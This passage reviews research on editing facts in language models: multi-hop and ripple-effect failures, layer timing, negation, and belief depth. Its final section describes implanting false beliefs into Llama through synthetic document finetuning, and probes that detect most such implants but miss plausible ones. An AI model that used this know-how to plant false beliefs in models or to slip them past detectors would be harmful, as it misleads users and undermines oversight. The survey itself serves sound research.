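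A simpler measure may better predict unwanted changes. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) measured how similar the hidden states of two facts are at the subject's last token in a single middle layer. Across three models and five editing methods, this similarity's correlation with the size of the change in unedited facts was on average 62.2% higher than GradSim's. For ROME on Llama 3, its correlation with the shift in the model's raw output scores was 0.801, compared with 0.389 for GradSim. They chose their 1,000 pairs of facts to cover a wide range of shifts, which probably makes both correlations higher than they would be for random pairs. The study measures how much an output changes, not whether it changes to the right answer.

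### Editing the implied facts too

If an edit doesn't also change the facts that follow from it, another option is to work out those facts and edit them too. In ChainEdit, Dong and colleagues search Wikidata for patterns such as "a person's mother is the spouse of their father" and keep those that a language model classifies as generally true. When an edit makes Carol the father of Alice, ChainEdit queries the model being edited for Carol's spouse. If the answer is Mary, it edits both facts in one batch, so that Alice's father is Carol and her mother is Mary.

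With MEMIT on Llama-3-8B, this raises logical generalization on popular edits from 18.6% to 58.7%. But the score for the two compositionality tests, which Dong and colleagues combine, rises only from 34.3% to 37.4%. The share of edits that succeed falls from 99.8% to 90.0%, because MEMIT handles several simultaneous facts about one subject badly. With a modified version of MEMIT, 98.2% of edits succeed and logical generalization reaches 61.5%.

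The gain is useful in practice, but it is mostly limited to the answers ChainEdit inserts, so edits still don't spread on their own. Dong and colleagues also repeated the test using only questions whose intermediate facts the model knew. Without ChainEdit, the modified MEMIT scored 19.5% on logical generalization, compared with 19.3% on the full set, so missing background knowledge explains almost none of its failures.

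*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that plans changes to the implied facts together with the protection of facts that should stay the same, and skips edits that look likely to fail. The paper reports that the method scored 72.1% on logical generalization on LLaMA3-8B, compared with 53.8% for ROME and 58.3% for MEMIT. Every method in the comparison, including ROME, also edited the implied facts, so these scores can't be compared with those of Cohen and colleagues. Even with these additional edits, ROME scored only 36.1% on relation specificity.

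### Do edits have settled consequences?

All of these scores assume that each question has a right answer after an edit. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that it often doesn't. Suppose a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, they could live in many other places. One philosophical approach is to choose the possible world most similar to ours, but people often can't agree on which world that is. The problem is worse for stranger edits. If the moon is made of cheese, it is unclear whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and called it rock. An edit also comes without a source or conversation that would help to interpret it.

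RippleEdits has this problem in its own main example. One of its handwritten rules gives a person the same mother as their sibling. Applied to the edit, the rule would make Carminowe's mother Prince's mother too, but in the relation specificity test the correct answer is still Mattie Shaw. Dong and colleagues describe the same ambiguity with fathers. When an edit makes two people siblings, either one could take the other's father, but they can't both do so. Cohen and colleagues checked 200 questions by hand for grammar and for whether the answer was the right type of thing, but not for whether it followed from the edit.

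The objection therefore weakens relation specificity most, since that test depends on deciding which facts an edit should leave unchanged. A new sibling clearly shouldn't change Prince's date of birth, but it might change who his mother is. The objection also weakens part of logical generalization. Prince must be Carminowe's sibling because "sibling" is symmetric, but applying rules about shared parents requires choosing which family the two belong to. Preservation is sound only if the edit adds a sibling rather than replacing one. The benchmark assumes this, but the sentence given to the model may not make it clear.

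Subject aliasing is unaffected, because Prince and Prince Roger Nelson are the same person. The compositionality tests are also largely valid, because they assume only that the other fact in the chain stays true. It is possible, but much less natural, to read the edit as implying that a brother of Prince would never have become a member of parliament. LLaMA gives the expected answer to about 78% of these questions when the edit is in its prompt, which suggests that the expected reading is usually the obvious one. ROME scores around 40% on the same tests, so most of its failures there are real.

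The objection is also weaker for the recent edits, because those facts are true and the real world determines which other facts are true alongside them. Even on these edits, ROME scores only 15.2% to 27.2% on logical generalization, depending on the model.

Hase and colleagues themselves tested editing in a setting where the right answers are known. They trained a small model, with 83 million parameters, on sentences about an artificial world in which some facts make others more likely. For example, where a person was educated affects their likely occupation. A Bayesian model of the same data supplied the correct probabilities after each edit. They edited the language model with a rank-one form of fine-tuning on MLP weights, not ROME. The edited model always gave the new fact, but when that fact should have changed the answer to a related question, the model was right only 1% of the time.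 The paper notes that a larger model might do better, but unclear consequences can't explain this result.

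## What an edit changes inside the model

MQuAKE and RippleEdits measure how often an edit fails to carry over to other questions. Experiments on models' hidden states help explain these failures. Whether an edit carries over depends a lot on the order in which a model looks up the facts it needs.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied how six unedited models complete two-hop prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". Here the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To find where each emerges, they copied the hidden state from one layer into a separate prompt that makes the model describe whatever entity the state encodes. Bridge entities tended to emerge in early layers, at the last token of the first hop ("Imagine"), and answers emerged in later layers, at the last token of the prompt. When the 40-layer Llama 2 13B answered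 correctly, the bridge entity first appeared around layer 8 on average and the answer around layer 17. The technique recovered the bridge entity in only 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it answered correctly, so models may handle some questions in another way.

This order can cause failures even without editing. If the bridge entity emerges late, the model may already have passed the layers that could supply the second fact. Biran and colleagues tested this by copying a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one and letting the model continue. For up to 66% of the questions a model had got wrong, at least one pair of layers produced the correct answer. That figure doesn't measure how well the technique would work in practice.

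### First-hop and second-hop edits

ROME changes one early MLP layer, and the change takes effect only when the vector entering that layer resembles the key computed from the subject's name. Suppose an edit gives John Lennon a new spouse. The prompt "The spouse of John Lennon is" contains his name, so the edited layer returns the new value. "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" doesn't contain his name, so the model has to form a representation of Lennon. If this happens after the edited layer, the edit has no effect and the later layers still produce Yoko Ono. An edit to the performer of "Imagine" doesn't have this problem with the same prompt, because the prompt contains the song's title.

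Zhiyuan He and colleagues tested this explanation in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* by making ROME edits to GPT-J at different depths. They used two-hop questions from MQuAKE and edited the first fact in 240 cases and the second in 359. Their prompt discouraged the model from writing out intermediate steps.

| Edited layers | First fact edited: recalls edit | First fact edited: two-hop accuracy | Second fact edited: recalls edit | Second fact edited: two-hop accuracy |
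|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 72.1 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 97.5 | 23.3 | 91.6 | 39.8 |

With an edit at layer 5, the model does much better when the edited fact comes first. At layer 20 the pattern reverses, as the explanation predicts.

The two-hop scores understate how much the order matters, because late edits are also less likely to hold when the question is reworded. At layer 20, the model recalls 28.1% of second-hop edits when asked about them directly, yet it answers 10.0% of the two-hop questions, or about 36 for every 100 edits it recalls. At layer 5, it answers about 5 for every 100. He and colleagues trace the poor recall to the key. They found that the average cosine similarity between the same subject's vectors in the original prompt and in a rewording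 falls from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25.

No single layer works well for both hops. MEMIT's edits to GPT-J cover layers 3 to 8, which are all early, so spreading an edit across them shouldn't help much with second hops. Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues used to choose the layers, doesn't solve the problem either. A 2023 study by Peter Hase and co-authors found that where causal tracing locates a fact does not predict where an edit will succeed.

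As a remedy, He and colleagues compute the same edit separately for six layers and apply all six changes together. This raises two-hop accuracy, averaged over first-hop and second-hop edits, from 16.1% to 31.6%. All of the gain comes from second-hop edits, since accuracy on first-hop edits falls from 28.3% to 23.3%.

On 100 CounterFact records, specificity falls from 76.3 to 17.0, so the model now usually prefers the new object for other subjects too. Its text also becomes much more repetitive. Both problems probably occur because each of the six changes is strong enough to produce the new answer alone, and together they overshoot.

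### Old answers and blocked answers

Even a single edit can be so strong that the model repeats the edited answer when a question asks for a fact about it. For example, if an edit makes the Eiffel Tower the world's tallest building, the model may answer "Eiffel Tower" instead of "France" when asked which country the tallest building is in. He and colleagues measured this by removing the edited answer from the model's possible outputs and counting how many more questions it got right. Of the questions the model answered correctly after the removal, it had previously gotten 29.8% wrong with an edit at layer 5 and 55.8% wrong with edits to six layers. When they removed the first-hop answer from the unedited model's outputs, the figure was 3.2%.

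When the blocking answer was removed, the model edited at layer 5 answered 121 questions correctly, almost as many as the unedited model's 125. This suggests that after an early first-hop edit, the model can often still work out the final answer but ranks the new bridge entity above it. But the counts don't match the paper's main accuracy scores, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The paper also reports that after an edit, the old answer is still among the model's ten most probable tokens in 46% of cases. He and colleagues take this as a sign that ROME adds a stronger competing signal and leaves the original fact in place. This interpretation fits how ROME works, but the 46% figure is weak evidence for it. If the question asks for a country, France might be in the top ten even if the model no longer associates it with the subject.

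Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*. They tested GPT-J with PMET, another locate-then-edit method, and counted old answers as well as new ones. When the edited facts came late in the chain, editing barely changed how often the model gave the old answer (44.3% of questions before and 41.9% after). When the edited facts came early, old answers fell from 38.4% to 23.6%.

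In RippleEdits, old answers made up at most 27% of the failures after ROME edits, but that figure combines questions that name the edited subject with questions that don't. The GPT-J results suggest two kinds of failure. A second-hop edit often doesn't take effect, while a first-hop edit takes effect but can disrupt the steps that follow.

### Repairs that reach more of the model

Zhang and colleagues also looked at where GPT-J retrieves the second fact. At the last token of a two-hop prompt, information about the bridge entity peaks in layers 15 to 17 and information about the answer in layers 21 to 24. When they suppressed the bridge entity in the MLP layers' output, the answer became less probable, mainly in layers 17 to 21. They conclude that the model retrieves a fact from early MLP layers when the prompt names the subject, and from later ones when it has to infer the subject.

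The editing method IFMET makes two edits for each fact. The first changes early layers using an ordinary prompt, such as "The capital city of Spain is". The second changes later layers using a two-hop prompt, such as "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". On multi-hop questions where the edited facts come late in the chain, accuracy rises from 6.5% with PMET to 33.4% with IFMET, without chain-of-thought prompting. The second edit seems to need both the later layers and the two-hop prompt. In a smaller test, IFMET scored 28.4%, compared with 17.7% using one-hop prompts in the later layers, 15.1% using two-hop prompts in the early layers, and 15.9% for PMET.

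Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) found in *CaKE* that timing is not the only obstacle. They examined cases where Llama-3-8B knew both facts but couldn't combine them. In the worst group, the model never used the bridge entity successfully in any two-hop question. The researchers could detect the entity at the last token in only 17.7% of those cases, compared with 67.8% when the model answered correctly. In another group, the bridge entity usually reached the last token, but the model still didn't produce the answer.

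CaKE deals with this by training the model on short tasks that use the new fact. If an edit changes a person's citizenship to Japanese, one task describes three people in different-coloured clothes and asks for the citizenship of the person in green. Another lists the pages on which a book mentions various countries and asks which page mentions this person's country. The training uses LoRA on all layers, adding small low-rank changes to the model's weight matrices.

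In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) present MCircKE, which restricts the training to a circuit, the set of connections between model components that contribute most to a particular answer. To find the circuit, they compare a multi-hop prompt about the original facts with a matching prompt about a different subject, and score each connection by its effect on the answer. They keep the top few thousand connections and train only the components those connections link.

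These are the multi-hop accuracies reported for each repair:

| Repair | What it changes | Model | ROME | MEMIT | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFMET | Early and late MLP layers | GPT-J, chain-of-thought | 18.1 | 12.3 | 31.0 |
| IFMET, as re-implemented for the CaKE paper | Early and late MLP layers | Llama-3-8B | 17.6 | 11.5 | 23.2 |
| CaKE | All layers | Llama-3-8B | 17.6 | 11.5 | 57.3 |
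| MCircKE | Components in the circuit | GPT-2 XL | 12.5 | 8.5 | 49.0 |
| MCircKE | Components in the circuit | GPT-J | 23.2 | not tested | 59.3 |

CaKE and MCircKE improve on ROME and MEMIT far more than IFMET does. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on GPT-J, CaKE scored 56.3%, only three points below MCircKE. The gap was larger on GPT-2 XL, where CaKE scored 40.5%.

In another test on GPT-2 Large, Zhao and colleagues trained only the MLP layers. This version scored 26.0% on multi-hop questions, compared with 67.7% for the circuit. It recalled 58.9% of the edited facts on their own, compared with 73.2% for the circuit. It therefore did worse mostly at using the new fact rather than recalling it, which suggests that attention has to change too.

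All three repairs use more information than the single fact triple that ROME needs. Zhang and colleagues built IFMET's two-hop prompts from MQuAKE's own triples, so the prompts may resemble the test questions. MCircKE needs the original chain of facts to find the circuit, but someone updating a model can't know every chain in which a new fact will matter. Zhao and colleagues also tested only one edit at a time.

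CaKE's tasks are less tied to the benchmark. But it scores 57.3%, more than twice the unedited model's 27.0%, so the training probably does more than add the new fact, and may also make the model better at two-step questions in general.

### Edits and the word "not"

A model that fails to chain facts could still represent the meaning of the edited fact correctly. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* by adding the word "not". One of their examples again uses Danielle Darrieux, with an edit that changes her mother tongue from French to English.

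They define four scores, each named with two letters. The first letter shows whether the edit statement is positive ("is English") or negative ("is not English"), and the second shows whether the test prompt is positive ("is") or negative ("is not"). Each score is the share of cases in which the model completes the prompt with the edit's target, here "English". PP and NN should be high because the statement and the prompt agree, while PN and NP should be low because "English" would contradict the edit statement.

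Liu and colleagues made 2,000 edits per dataset, in batches of 100, with nine locate-then-edit methods. MEMIT's scores on Llama-3-8B were:

| Dataset | PP | PN | NN | NP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 |
| zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 |

On Multi-CounterFact, an edit stating that Darrieux's mother tongue is *not* English would usually make the model answer that it is. The design of these methods helps explain this. In a GPT-style model, a token's hidden state doesn't depend on later tokens. The state at "Darrieux" is therefore the same whether the prompt continues with "is" or "is not", so the edited layers return the same value there. Only later processing could distinguish the two prompts.

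The PN scores are harder to interpret than the NP scores because Liu and colleagues don't report how the unedited models complete negative prompts. If Llama already continues "Darrieux's mother tongue is not" with "French", its failure after the edit reflects a weakness it already had. This is plausible, since Qin and colleagues found that a statement and its negation have very similar gradients. NP avoids this problem because an unedited model would be unlikely to give "English" as her mother tongue. MEMIT's PN score of 6.2 on Wiki-CounterFact shows that edited models don't always ignore the negation.

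In a second test, the models labeled the new fact, written as a full statement, as true or false. Liu and colleagues excluded statements that a model labeled true both before and after editing. After MEMIT edits, Llama-3-8B labeled 64.6% of the remaining Multi-CounterFact statements true, and Qwen2.5-7B labeled 37.3% true. On MQuAKE, the figures were 32.8% for Llama and 14.9% for Qwen.

Liu and colleagues treat these results as evidence that edits rely on shortcuts, much as a tiny change to an image can make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. But Llama's 64.6% partly counts against that view, because a bare link from "Darrieux" to "English" would not obviously lead a model to answer "true". A control with other false statements about the same subjects would show whether the models were responding to the new fact or had just become more likely to answer "true".

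### Belief depth

The most demanding tests come from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which defines belief depth as how much an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. Slocum, Minder and colleagues measure it by whether the model uses the fact in tasks only indirectly related to it (generality), keeps to the fact when challenged or asked to check its own beliefs (robustness), and represents the fact internally in the same way as true statements.

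The researchers implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The facts ranged from plausible recent events to blatant errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. One was that cakes should bake at 450°F, not 350°F. To test whether the model generalized this fact, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's equipment budget. To test robustness, they told the model that its training had included something false and asked what it really believed, or had another model argue against the fact over four turns. The third measure used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to distinguish true from false statements by the model's hidden states.

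Slocum and colleagues compare three ways of implanting a fact: a persuasive system prompt, AlphaEdit, and synthetic document finetuning. Synthetic document finetuning trains the model on generated articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the fact as true. They used 40,000 documents per fact, or about 20 million tokens, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

AlphaEdit did poorly on all three measures. It often implanted one aspect or consequence of a fact, but not a coherent belief. Prompted models applied the facts widely but often stopped using them when challenged.

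Finetuning on documents scored well on all three measures for most facts, but much worse for blatantly false ones. A model finetuned on documents stating the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, yet labeled it false when prompted to find the errors in a text.

Results from the standard probe need careful interpretation because prompted models also appeared to represent most of the false facts as true, though the models often abandoned those facts when challenged. Slocum and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B, with new probes trained to detect implanted falsehoods. These probes detected most of the false facts. They missed only facts implanted by document finetuning in the two most plausible categories, namely all of the false events set after the model's training data ended and three of the five set shortly before.

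This comparison tests ROME and MEMIT only indirectly, because it uses AlphaEdit to represent the whole locate-then-edit family. Each fact came with several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, partly to settle which consequences should follow. To use AlphaEdit, Slocum and colleagues had to break this description into single-sentence claims and rewrite each one as a change from an old object to a new one. AlphaEdit was not designed for such multi-part facts, and it was compared with training on 40,000 documents. Its failure shows that it is a poor way to implant a detailed false belief, but is weaker evidence of how well it can change one simple fact.

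Another of the paper's experiments helps explain why finetuning did better. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training texts at 40,000 but varied their diversity. When all the texts paraphrased the same description, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on the tests of generality. ROME also works from a single statement of the fact, and it too produces good recall of the fact but few of its consequences.

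The second experiment limited the finetuning to rank-one changes. This worked much less well than the usual higher-rank training after one pass through the documents, but implanted strong beliefs after ten. A rank-one change can therefore hold a well-integrated fact, although LoRA normally changes many matrices and ROME changes only one.

Synthetic documents don't always have such wide effects. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) used them to train models on factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The models' attitudes changed on questions directly about these subjects but not on loosely related ones, and their behaviour on practical tasks didn't change. These subjects involve opinions as well as facts, so the result doesn't contradict Slocum and colleagues' findings, but it suggests those findings may not extend to every kind of belief.
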